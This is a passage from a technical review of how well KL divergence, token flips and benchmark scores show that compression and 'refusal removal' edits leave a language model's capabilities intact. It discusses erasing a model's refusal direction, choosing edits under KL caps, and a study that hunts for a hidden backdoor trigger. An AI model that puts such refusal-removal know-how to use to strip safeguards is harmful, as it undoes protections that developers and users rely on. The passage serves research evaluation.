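Even then, the bound limits changes in probabilities, not in graded scores, because a tiny shift can change which option is most likely. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, an edit that turns 51% and 49% into 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. If every question in a benchmark were that close, accuracy could fall from 100% to zero with the same KL divergence.

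On most questions, real models favor one token more strongly than that. When the original's leading token is more than 45 percentage points ahead of the next, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats at that position can't change which token leads. At 0.01 nats, a lead of 15 points is enough. Felicio proved a bound, based on total variation, on how many tokens change, and found that compressed models change several times fewer than it allows. The guarantees in the table cover the worst case, and a typical edit may do much less harm than they permit. But anyone who offers a small KL divergence as proof of preservation is relying on the guarantee, which is weak at 0.1 nats.

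### Why the guarantee runs out in a long answer

Small per-token divergences add up over a long answer. By the *chain rule*, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the KL divergences at each position, averaged over the beginnings that the original model would write. If the token-averaged KL is 0.01 nats, the total over a 300-token answer is 3 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to 1.22, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. The bound stops being informative at 2 nats, or 200 tokens. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter for large divergences, but at 3 nats it still allows a change of up to 97 percentage points.

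An edited model can fail almost every time even when the total KL divergence over a response is only 3 nats. Suppose the original model always writes the same correct 300-token solution, while the edited model has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each token. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats per token, or 3 nats in total, but the edited model completes the solution correctly only about 5% of the time.

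The same KL divergence can also occur with no loss of capability. Suppose that at every position the original model splits its probability evenly between two equally good words, and the edited model gives them 57% and 43%. The KL divergence is again 0.01 nats per token and 3 nats in total. The edited model's word choices shift slightly, but all its answers are as good as before. The KL divergence alone cannot distinguish this model from the one that fails 95% of the time.

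To guarantee that no probability changes by more than seven percentage points over a 300-token answer, the total KL divergence must stay at or below 0.01 nats, or about 0.00003 nats per token. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so their per-token limit would be even lower.

*Sparse but Critical* offers evidence of how much a few positions can matter. It compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems. In one trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. Yet the trained model solved about 25% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with about 8% for the base model.

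The team then let the trained model write solutions but took the next token from the base model wherever the two diverged strongly. Replacing about 29 tokens per solution, or 5% of the total, lowered accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader. When the base model wrote the solutions and the trained model supplied about 38 tokens in each, accuracy rose from 8.2% to above 25%. A second trained model had improved more, to 45%, and undoing its gain took about 170 replaced tokens per solution, still only a tenth of the text.

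Reinforcement learning on mathematics selects for changes that affect mathematical answers. Refusal removal does not, so an edit of the same average size might affect a model's mathematical accuracy far less. The team also found that *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, spread its changes over many more positions. The experiments still show that two models can agree at almost every position in a text and differ threefold in accuracy.

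### What an average can hide

Published KL values are nearly always averages over prompts, which can hide a severe failure on one prompt. Suppose that 99 prompts have a first-token KL of 0.01 nats and one has 5 nats. The average is (99 × 0.01 + 5)/100, or about 0.06 nats, which is below a cap of 0.1. If the original model was practically certain of its first token on that one prompt, a KL of 5 nats means that the edited model gives the token a probability of less than 1%. If that prompt was the only request for Portuguese in the set, the edit may have ruined the model's Portuguese without pushing the average over the cap.

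The average limits how common such failures can be, but only among the prompts in the set. Since KL divergence can't be negative, an average of 0.1 nats means that at most a tenth of the prompts can reach 1 nat, and at most one in fifty can reach 5. Publishing the largest values along with the average, or a separate average for each kind of task, would reveal a failure that the overall average hides.

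Averaging also weakens the link between KL and total variation. Suppose two edits both have a token-averaged KL of 0.1 nats. If the first changes every position by 0.1 nats, the average total variation can be up to 22 percentage points. If the second changes one position in ten by 1 nat and leaves the rest unchanged, the average can be at most 7 points. Felicio attributes to this effect the finding that the same KL corresponds to different numbers of changed tokens on different texts, with fewer on grade-school mathematics, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

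Fewer changed tokens can still do more damage, if they are the digits in a calculation.

### What the first token leaves out

First-token KL divergence compares only the original and edited models' probabilities for the first token of an answer, so it can miss damage that appears later. A chat model solving a word problem may start with "To", "Let's" or "First", before it has written any of the working. An edit could leave the probabilities of these openings unchanged and still damage the multiplication that comes 80 tokens later. The measure is even less informative for some reasoning models, which begin every answer with the same marker to open the working. Both models give that marker a probability close to 1, so the KL divergence is close to zero whatever else the edit has done.

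First-token KL can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose the original model opens 90% of its answers with "Sure" and 10% with "Here", and an edit reverses the two proportions without changing anything that follows. The first-token KL is then 1.76 nats. Young's 2025 comparison treats values above 1.0 as a sign of a significant shift in the model's distribution, but here the edit changed only how often each opening word appears.

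*Watch the Weights* (2025) found the same effect while looking for a hidden trigger in a model. It compared the model's first-token distributions for harmless prompts, ordinary harmful prompts and harmful prompts containing the trigger. The KL divergence between the harmless and ordinary harmful prompts was large because answers to the harmful ones usually began with "Sorry", while answers to the harmless ones often began with "Sure". The study compared sets of prompts in a single model rather than an original model with an edited one, but it confirms that conventional opening words can produce a large KL divergence without any difference in ability.

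This matters more in refusal removal than it would elsewhere, because a refusal often starts at the first token. Arditi and colleagues quickly estimated whether a model would refuse from the probability of the first tokens of stock refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Original models sometimes refuse harmless requests too. If the original model had a 10% chance of starting its answer to a harmless request with a refusal, and the edit reduces that to 0.1%, the first-token KL for that prompt is 0.37 nats, even though the edited model is more useful there.

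A first-token KL value can't be scaled up to the whole answer, because the start of an answer isn't representative of the rest. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence was highest near the beginning of a solution, lower through the middle and slightly higher again at the end, though individual solutions varied widely around this pattern. Young's 2026 study found no correlation between the first-token KL of edited models and their measured change in capability.

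### Where the limit of 0.1 came from

A first-token KL of 0.1 nats has become a common threshold for judging whether an edit preserved a model. Its earliest use in this literature appears to be in an appendix to the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. When choosing an edit for a model, they discarded candidates with an average first-token KL of 0.1 or more on their 32 harmless instructions. Their one-sentence explanation was that this filters out candidates that significantly change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. The 13 edits they kept had values between 0.014 and 0.092.

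They used a KL of 0.1 as a filter, then measured benchmarks and losses for evidence that the model's capability was preserved. Their results don't suggest that a value below 0.1 guarantees an undamaged model. The edit of Qwen 7B had a first-token KL of 0.069 and lowered the model's GSM8K score by 6.3 points. The edit of Qwen 1.8B had a slightly higher KL, 0.077, but lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

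Wang and colleagues used the same filter in 2025 to maintain the model's general performance, but raised its threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. By Pinsker's inequality, this raises the upper limit on the change in a one-token answer's probability from 22 to 32 percentage points. Young's 2025 comparison returned to 0.1 but used it to judge finished models.

Young's 2026 study again capped KL divergence at 0.1, mainly so that every model faced the same limit, and repeated the selection with caps of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. It also measured capability independently on five benchmarks. The two largest losses were in models that met the 0.1 cap, and Young concluded that first-token KL did not bound the loss of capability. The cap is also not very precise, since one model that met it during selection measured 0.107 when Young tested the finished version.

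None of these four papers uses measured capability to set its KL limit. To do that, researchers would have to edit many models to different degrees, measure both KL and benchmark scores, and find the KL value below which losses stay acceptably small. That value would probably differ between models and sets of prompts, and the 2026 study suggests that for first-token KL it may not exist. Until someone does this, 0.1 is a convention. It can help discard edits that changed a model drastically, but a KL just under 0.1 doesn't justify saying that capability was preserved.

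### Numerical errors near zero

The discussion so far assumes that the software calculates the KL divergence correctly. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that PyTorch, the software library researchers use to build and run most open-weight models, often calculates it incorrectly when two distributions are close. PyTorch users have reported negative KL values since 2019, and the standard advice has been to replace them with zero.

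The problem comes from subtracting nearly equal numbers. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the edited model gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The two terms of the sum are about −0.000999 and +0.001001, and they add up to a KL divergence of 0.000002 nats. An error of 0.2% in either term would be as large as the result. When the difference between the two distributions shrinks by a factor of ten, the terms also shrink by a factor of ten, but the KL divergence shrinks by a factor of a hundred. Rounding errors don't shrink with it, so KL values are least reliable for the models closest to the original.

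Yang and colleagues tested both of PyTorch's ways of computing KL. One applies textbook formulas to standard families of distributions, such as the normal. The other takes lists of probabilities, and people use it for language models. The team generated about 8.5 million test inputs with true divergences from 1 nat down to 10⁻¹⁵, and calculated the correct value for each with a method that tracks its own rounding error.

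With ordinary inputs and 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, the textbook formulas were wrong by 1% or more in only 0.1% of calculations where the divergence was between 0.1 and 1 nat. Near 10⁻⁷ nats, they were wrong by that much in 86% of calculations, and at still smaller divergences about three in ten results were negative. With 16-bit numbers, which hold about three digits, the same problems began at around 0.001 nats. The study deliberately included many tiny divergences, so these rates don't describe an average user's calculations.

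They also tested the functions on a language model, using 16-bit numbers to compute the KL divergence from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to each of six compressed copies on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. For the two copies closest to the original, which stored each weight in eight bits, PyTorch's usual function gave an average KL that was 19.0% and 4.4% too low, and it returned negative values for 30% and 12% of the tokens. With a different averaging setting, the same function gave exactly zero, and a third method gave infinity for almost every token, because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for the 16-bit format and had become zero.

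Replacing the negative values with zero hides the problem but leaves the incorrect positive values unchanged. Repairing the function wasn't enough either. When Yang and colleagues did so, the error for the first copy changed from −19.0% to +16.5%, because the probabilities had lost precision before they reached the function. Accurate results required a calculation that starts from the *logits*, the raw scores a model produces before software converts them into probabilities. This method matched a high-precision reference on every token.

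If the software used 32-bit numbers, these errors hardly affect whether a first-token KL comes out as 0.08 or 0.12, but they matter for claims that an edited model is practically identical to the original. When Yang and colleagues compressed one layer of the model at a time, the true divergences were between 0.00004 and 0.00026 nats per token, and PyTorch's function gave a negative average for 24 of the 28 layers. A guarantee of seven points over a 300-token answer would require an even smaller divergence, 0.00003 nats per token. A tester who reports such a small figure without computing it from the logits may be reporting mostly rounding error.

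KL divergence measurements also have a floor that no formula can remove, because a model doesn't produce exactly the same probabilities each time it runs. Software can process a text all at once or token by token with stored intermediate results, and the two methods should agree, but rounding makes them differ slightly. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run open-weight models, the true KL divergence between two such runs of the same unedited model was 0.0011 nats. A tester can measure this floor by comparing the original model with itself under the conditions used for the edited model. A difference no larger than the floor can't be attributed to the edit.

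## Experiments on compressed models

Studies of compression have measured distance and capability together on many more models than studies of refusal removal, which have covered a few dozen at most. Compression either stores a model's weights at lower precision (*quantization*) or deletes some of them (*pruning*). Like refusal removal, it alters a model that people want to keep otherwise unchanged, and they often cite perplexity or KL divergence as evidence that nothing was lost. Researchers can also vary the strength of compression to make a series of copies that runs from nearly perfect to useless, then compare how far each copy moved from the original with how well it performs.

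### Equal accuracy with different answers

In 2024, the usual evidence that compression had done no harm was a benchmark score close to the original's. Dutta and colleagues also counted *answer flips*, benchmark items that go from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. On seven benchmarks, six quantization methods mostly changed the accuracy of chat models by less than two points but flipped up to 13.6% of answers.

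On GSM8K, an 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5%, the same as the original, although 12.4% of its answers had flipped between correct and incorrect. The benchmark has 1,319 test questions, so about 82 answers flipped in each direction.

This balance is surprising because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more easily because models are less confident in them. When the chat version of Llama-2 70B answered an MMLU question correctly, the probability of its top option exceeded that of the next by 0.76 on average. When it answered wrongly, the average gap was 0.43. One method of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and about half of the changed wrong answers became right. The original model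 had answered 63% of the questions correctly, so 3.2% of all answers went from right to wrong and 2.4% went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, although about 5.6% of the answers flipped.

KL divergence tracked these flips closely. Across the models and methods that the team tested on MMLU, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means they put the models in the same order and a value near 0 means the orders are unrelated. The team computed KL on the benchmark's own answer options, so both measures were based on the same questions. KL computed on other text might track the flips less well.

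KL divergence also reflected the noise that Dutta and colleagues deliberately added, but perplexity did not. As the noise grew, the perplexity of Llama-2 13B on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.70, while its KL divergence from the original model rose from 0 to 5.67 nats. The share of tokens in the text that the model would have chosen by greedy decoding fell from 61% to 22%.

An answer flip counts the same whether the compressed copy got better or worse, so a high number of flips doesn't prove a loss of capability. Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning, and they tested for an actual loss in longer answers using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of ten. The original Llama-2 70B scored 7.4, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.8 and 7.2. But three of the six copies of Llama-2 13B scored higher than their original, which they attributed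 to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise could account for part of the larger model's losses, so the evidence that flips go with worse writing is weaker than the evidence that flips are common.

### From divergence to changed tokens

When a model uses greedy decoding, an answer flip starts with a *token flip*, a position where the most likely token changes. Felicio measured how many token flips accompany a given divergence, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The alterations fell into nine families, including several kinds of quantization and pruning, the removal of whole layers, and random noise added to the weights. Each copy processed the same text as its original under teacher forcing. The text came from five sets, including grade-school mathematics, exam questions and Wikipedia articles.

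For any one model and set of text, the number of token flips grew roughly as the square root of KL, so four times the KL meant about twice as many flips. If compression shifts a model's logits by a small amount, the gap between the two leading tokens shifts in proportion. Doubling the shift then roughly doubles the number of positions where the second token overtakes the first, but makes KL four times as large, because KL grows with the square of the shift.

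A reduction in KL divergence overstates the improvement in the model's choices. Google released versions of Gemma 3 trained to withstand 4-bit quantization. These had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence of ordinary 4-bit copies, but 55% to 77% of the token flips.

The flip rate grew in proportion to the square root of KL from about 0.001 to 0.25 nats, and faster above that. Within one model and one set of text, all nine families stayed within about 5.5% of a common curve. But across models and texts, the factor that converts the square root of KL into a flip rate ranged from 0.130 to 0.565. A KL of 0.01 nats, whose square root is 0.1, could therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipping.

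Most of this fourfold range comes from averaging, because the same average KL means fewer flips when it is concentrated in a few tokens. If every token has a KL of 0.01 nats, the square root of the KL averages 0.1. If one token in 25 has a KL of 0.25 nats and the rest have zero, the average KL is the same, but the square root averages only 0.02, which implies a fifth as many flips. Felicio attributes about 70% of the variation in the conversion factor to this effect. The effect is weakest on Wikipedia articles, where models are uncertain about many more tokens than in grade-school mathematics.

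Total variation, which is an upper bound on the change in any token's probability, doesn't have this problem. Both it and the chance of a flip grow in proportion to the shift at each token, so its average over a text stays proportional to the share of tokens that flip. The median copy had 1.05 token flips per unit of total variation, and 95% of the copies had between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average total variation is 0.03, a reader can expect roughly 3% of tokens to flip, without knowing which text the tester used.

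Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with the smaller KL had fewer flips. KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs when both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text. When the models and texts differed, KL was wrong in 10.8% of pairs and total variation in 1.3%. People who publish models with refusals removed often choose their own prompts, so comparing KL values from different publications is less reliable than comparing values for the same model and text.

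Felicio also wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on Python code. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight, but in each model at least one family of alterations deviated from a common KL curve by more than 5.5%. In a later test of three new models, one had a ratio of about 0.9 on code. Total variation is therefore a good estimate of token flips in compressed models, with an error of perhaps 10% on unfamiliar material.

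### The same divergence with opposite results

The number of flipped tokens is not enough to show whether a model's answers got worse. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B in two ways that produced the same KL on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same rate of token flips. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also takes into account how active each weight's inputs are, raised it by 4.8 points.

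The two copies' accuracy differed by 38 points, and the simplest explanations for why KL was misleading don't apply. Both copies were pruned versions of the same original model. KL was measured on every token, not only the first, and on solutions to the same kind of problem that the accuracy test used.

The case involves one model, and Felicio gives no margin of error. Wanda's gain may be noise, since GSM8K scores vary between runs. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports that a compressed copy of another model scored 89.0 on this benchmark against the original's 84.9, and attributes the difference to ordinary sampling variation. A gap of 38 points is much harder to explain as noise. One case can't show how often equal divergences come with unequal losses, but it is enough to refute a rule that equal divergence means equal loss.

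Felicio doesn't explain why the two copies differed so much. Magnitude pruning may have flipped more of the tokens that decide an answer, such as digits, while Wanda flipped words with equally good alternatives. Errors may also have spread further in one copy when it wrote its own solutions, and teacher forcing can't detect that spread.

How much capability a model loses at a given distance from the original also depends on the model. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* tested 4-bit copies of two Llama models compressed with the same method. In both, the average total variation from the original was about 0.05. The 8-billion-parameter copy kept 97.9% of its original's average benchmark score, and the 70-billion-parameter copy kept 99.9%.

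### Where distance does predict damage

The same paper offers the strongest evidence for KL. It added random noise of increasing strength to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and finding information in long documents. Every model kept its original accuracy as long as the token-averaged KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that, accuracy fell, at first roughly in proportion to KL. Mathematics and coding were more sensitive than finding information, and larger models tolerated more noise.

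A KL of 0.01 nats per token can ruin a 300-token answer in the worst case, but random noise did not have this effect. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* also used 15 answers from Qwen3-8B to compare the model with a copy compressed to an average total variation of about 0.01. Under teacher forcing, the copy's most likely token differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions, and the paper classed all of these changes as stylistic.

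Nikolić and colleagues tested compressed models that people download, using 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 copies of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They measured each copy's KL divergence from the original model on Wikipedia text. They also averaged each copy's scores on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, following instructions and using software tools, and added a knowledge benchmark for Devstral.

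Across all copies of each model, a higher KL went with a lower average score. The relationship disappeared among the copies closest to the original, those with a KL of at most 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. The table gives the rank correlation between KL and average score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Copies compared | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (−0.89 to −0.39), 28 copies | −0.86 (−0.95 to −0.68), 41 copies |
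| Low KL | 0.00 (−0.53 to +0.54), 17 copies | −0.24 (−0.63 to +0.33), 16 copies |
| High KL | −0.80 (−1.00 to −0.29), 11 copies | −0.94 (−0.99 to −0.81), 25 copies |

To explain the pattern, Nikolić and colleagues split the change in a benchmark score into two parts. If a benchmark has N questions, V of the answers flip, and a share f of those flips are improvements, then:

change in score = V(2f − 1)/N

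Suppose 40 answers flip on a benchmark of 500 questions. If half of the flips are improvements, the score stays the same. If only a quarter are, the copy gains 10 answers and loses 30, and its score falls by four percentage points.

Among the low-KL copies, KL predicted V, the number of flips, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with f were −0.14 and −0.41, and neither was statistically significant. Across all copies, the correlations with f were −0.70 and −0.86, so the copies with the highest KL also had a larger share of harmful flips. This makes sense for heavy compression, because random damage that breaks a model's reasoning seldom turns a wrong answer into a right one.

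The team tried 14 variants of the metric, including the median KL, the KL of the worst 1% of tokens, several versions of perplexity, longer passages, and KL measured only on answers to instructions. Among the low-KL copies, no variant had a correlation with the average score stronger than 0.25 in either direction.

Nikolić and colleagues then measured KL on the answers to individual coding problems, where it had the best chance of predicting whether a copy would succeed. For five low-KL copies of Qwen, KL was only 8% to 22% higher on problems the copy failed than on problems it solved. They also compared pairs of copies on problems that exactly one of the two had solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

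These results are easy to overstate. Because the team chose the KL cutoffs so that the correlation below them would not be significant, its absence there is partly a result of that choice. As a check, they selected copies that had kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and again found weak correlations (−0.07 and −0.23). But selecting copies with similar scores also weakens any correlation with those scores. The average scores of the 17 low-KL copies of Qwen differed by at most 2.4 points, and some of that difference was probably noise, which no measure can predict. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a moderate correlation.

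The highest-scoring copy of Qwen had a KL of 0.050 nats, about six times that of a copy that scored 1.3 points lower. Nikolić and colleagues work at ByteShape, which published the higher-scoring copy and many of the others in the study. Because of this conflict of interest, an independent replication would be valuable.

In the study's lists of models, 16 of the 17 low-KL copies of Qwen kept at least 99% of the original's average score. For compressed models, a low token-averaged KL is therefore reasonable evidence that the average score is close to the original's, but poor evidence that one good copy is better than another. Even a close average can hide a loss on one benchmark. Numerical errors can make rankings by KL worse. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* used KL values to choose which eight layers of a model to protect from compression. One 16-bit calculation got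 four of them wrong, and the resulting model's true KL was 9.8% higher.

### From compression to refusal removal

Some of these findings apply to any pair of models. The formula for the change in score is arithmetic, so it holds for edited models as well as compressed ones. The square-root relation should also hold as a single edit gradually increases in strength, as long as the changes stay small, because KL grows with the square of a small shift whatever caused it. The factor that converts KL into flips could still differ between edits.

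Felicio found that compression shifts a model's outputs much as random noise does, and the more useful regularities depend on this. At positions where the two most likely tokens were close in probability, compression narrowed the gap in 50.4% of cases and widened it in the rest. A calculation assuming purely random noise predicted the ratio of token flips to total variation with an average error of about 4%. Removing whole layers, the least noise-like of the nine alterations, produced about 5.5% fewer flips than the common curve predicted. The study did not test fine-tuning, and Felicio warns that the effects of fine-tuning "must be checked, not assumed".

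Refusal removal targets a particular behaviour, so there is less reason than with compression to expect its side effects to resemble noise. It might do less harm at the same KL divergence. If an edit mainly changes how answers begin, or makes refusals of harmless requests less likely, most of the divergence falls on tokens unrelated to mathematics or coding.

An edit that removes refusals might also do more harm than compression. If the part of the model it alters also helps the model keep track of negation, the edit would push many answers in the same wrong direction, for example on every question that contains "not" or "except". In the models that Dutta and colleagues compressed, accuracy held up because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A systematic fault wouldn't produce those gains, so a similar number of answer flips could lower the score much further.

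The thresholds of 0.01, 0.027 and 0.064 nats don't apply directly to edited models. They are averages over every token of particular texts, so a first-token KL of 0.05 nats can't show whether an edited model is in the range where compressed models kept their scores.

Even so, the pruning case means that anyone who treats a small KL as sufficient has to justify doing so. At 0.10 nats, the limit many people use for refusal removal, a KL averaged over every token of the relevant task did not distinguish a model that had lost 33 points from one that had lost none. A first-token KL on unrelated prompts contains less information about that task. It could work better only if refusal removal had more uniform effects than pruning, and the compression studies give no reason to think it does.

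Felicio recommends counting token flips directly whenever a tester can run both models on the task, since this takes no more work than computing a divergence. Researchers could use the same runs to test whether the regularities hold for refusal removal. They would need many edited models, with KL, total variation, token flips and answer flips measured on the same tasks.

Many people run compressed copies of edited models, so a study of refusal removal would have to separate the effects of the edit from those of compression. In the 8-bit copy of Command R+, compression alone flipped one in eight answers on GSM8K. Compressing the original model in the same way before the comparison removes most of this problem, although compression may still affect the two models somewhat differently.

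## Benchmark scores before and after refusal removal

Most published benchmark scores for edited models come from studies of other questions, in which researchers ran a benchmark only to check that the edit had not badly damaged the model. Few of these researchers examined whether KL divergence would have predicted the scores. The scores are still useful for comparing benchmarks, because an edit that appears harmless on one can lower the score on another.

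### One-letter answers and a random control

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) studied whether a model can recognise that somebody else wrote the beginning of its answer. They suspected that refusal played a part, so they removed refusals from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each one on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after. The models could write at most four tokens per question, and the software took the first A, B, C or D among them as the answer.

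| Model | Original score | Change after refusal removal (points) | Change after removing a random direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

A *direction* is a fixed pattern across the thousands of numbers in a model's activations at each token, and the edit in this study erases one direction associated with refusing. As a control, shown in the last column, Nguyen and colleagues erased a direction chosen at random. If a model's score fell equally after both edits, that would suggest that erasing any direction does harm. If it fell only after refusal removal, the harm would come from losing that particular direction, perhaps because the model also needs it for other tasks. Testers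 who compare only the original and edited models can't tell these explanations apart.

Four of the six models' scores rose slightly after refusal removal, and only Qwen3-32B's changed by more than 0.7 points. Its score fell by 2.1 points but rose by 0.1 after the random edit, which is consistent with harm specific to refusal removal, though the fall could also be chance. It amounts to 21 questions, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many answers flipped between right and wrong. If about 100 did, chance alone would produce a net change that large in about 4% of models, and in at least one model out of six about a fifth of the time.

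A random direction is also a lenient control. It usually carries little of the model's activity, so erasing it disturbs the model less than erasing a heavily used direction. Refusal removal could therefore do more harm than the control just because it is a bigger disturbance. A stricter control would erase another direction that the model uses about as much as the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues' two comparison edits may come closer to that, and both lowered the MMLU score more than refusal removal did.

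The result for Gemma-3-12B raises doubts about how much MMLU can detect. Nguyen and colleagues chose their edits under a cap on KL divergence, but no candidate edit for this model met even a relaxed cap. They concluded that the edit they used removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour along with the refusals. The model's MMLU score still barely changed, from 71.2% before the edit to 71.3% after.

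The scoring rule may also have affected the results. In a separate check on 500 MMLU questions, with the same four-token limit, the unedited Qwen3-14B scored 75.6%, almost 11 points higher than in the table. The other five models' scores differed by at most 2.6 points between the two samples. Sampling is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Qwen3-14B's, so something other than the model's knowledge probably affected one of its scores. For example, a model that opens with a phrase instead of a letter can be marked wrong even if it would have gone on to give the right one.

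### Hard problems with long working

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, got a less favourable result. They edited four reasoning models and tested them on three difficult benchmarks: AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (460 reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard). The edited models did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically losing between 5% and 30% of the original model's score. These losses are relative, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% loss.

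Yamaguchi and colleagues plotted the scores with error bars of one standard error. The errors are large because the benchmarks are small. If a model attempts each problem once and solves half of them, the standard error is about 9 points on AIME, 3.6 on GPQA Diamond and 2.3 on BBEH Mini. A relative loss of 10% on AIME would then be a difference of one or two problems, which by itself is weak evidence of lost capability.

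The consistency of the losses is more convincing than the size of any one of them. If the edits had no effect and the 12 comparisons were independent, 10 or more would show a loss only about 2% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since each model appears three times, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. In the first, its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points after the edit. In the second, its score must have fallen on at least one of the three benchmarks, because the study found only two exceptions to the decline. The edits also differed, so the choice of benchmarks may not fully explain the different results.

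Tests that require long reasoning are likely to reveal damage that one-letter answers miss. To pick a letter, a model only has to rank the right option above the others once. In an AIME solution, rare errors can add up over thousands of tokens, and the model has to keep track of intermediate results, detect when an approach has failed and stop at the right point. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test like MMLU, but a reasoning model works through each question before choosing, so damage to any of these skills can change its answer.

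The difficulty of the questions could explain the losses just as well. Models are less certain of their answers to hard questions, and Dutta and colleagues found that uncertain answers flip more easily. Neither study separated the two explanations by giving both versions of a model the same questions, once with room to write out its working and once without.

Benchmarks where the model writes out its working don't always show a loss. The 13 older chat models that Arditi and colleagues edited lost less than a point on average on GSM8K, and Wallace and colleagues say that their edited gpt-oss kept its capabilities on GPQA.

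### Answers that never arrive

A reasoning model can also fail by never reaching an answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues limited how many tokens a model could write and counted how often it reached the limit before finishing. For GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two versions of the edit they tried raised the share of unfinished cases from 2.4% to 39.9%, and the other raised it to 4.1%. Some of the unfinished text repeated itself in a loop, and some was gibberish.

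They counted these cases on requests that all four original models refuse, so the rates on mathematics problems may differ. The benchmark losses came from the version with the lower rate, so unfinished answers may account for only a small part of those losses.

Abliterlitics, an open-source project that tests edited models, ran 12 edited versions of one Google reasoning model, and the original, on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Its audit, *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, has not been peer reviewed. For each model, it reports a score on all the problems, the share left unanswered because the model never finished its working, and a score on the answered problems only.

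| Version | Score on all problems | Unanswered | Score on answered problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| Edited model A | 71.4% | 19.6% | 88.9% |
| Edited model B | 68.1% | 21.2% | 86.4% |
| Edited model C | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| Edited model D | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Range of the other eight | 80.6–83.4% | 6.9–8.6% | 87.8–90.6% |

The score on all problems is the score on the answered ones multiplied by the share answered. For model D, that is 0.860 × 0.618, or 53.1%. Model D solved about 700 problems, compared with about 1,080 for the original, and model A solved about 140 fewer than the original. The last column alone is misleading because it covers only answered problems. In that column, model D is 2.7 points below the original and model A is slightly above it.

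Abliterlitics attributes the gap between the two scores to a failure to finish reasoning, not a loss of capability. If model C gets 88% of its finished answers right, the edit probably hasn't damaged its arithmetic much, and anyone repairing the model should look at why it fails to stop. But the model has still failed every problem it doesn't answer.

The score on answered problems can also hide damage to the reasoning itself, because each model is graded on a different set of problems. For example, suppose a benchmark has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones. The original model answers all of them and gets 76 easy ones and 10 hard ones right, a score of 86%. The edited model answers all the easy problems, getting 70 right, but loops on every hard one. Its score on answered problems is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, which looks like an improvement even though it solves fewer easy problems and no hard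 ones. Grading both models only on the problems they both answered would reveal the loss on easy problems but not the loss on hard ones.

The share of unanswered problems depends partly on the token limit. A higher limit might allow a model that now needs more tokens to finish, but it wouldn't help one that keeps repeating the same paragraph. The original model had the same limit, though, and left only 7.6% of the problems unanswered. A test like Nguyen and colleagues' MMLU check can't detect either fault because it stops the model after four tokens.

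### What a lower TruthfulQA score means

TruthfulQA scores fall more consistently after refusal removal than scores on any other benchmark. TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The correct option for that question is that there is no scientific evidence they do, and the incorrect options are various claims that they do. In the usual multiple-choice versions, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, as it does for HellaSwag. The MC1 score is how often the model gives the correct option the highest probability. MC2 uses several true and false options and measures the share of the probability that goes to the true ones.

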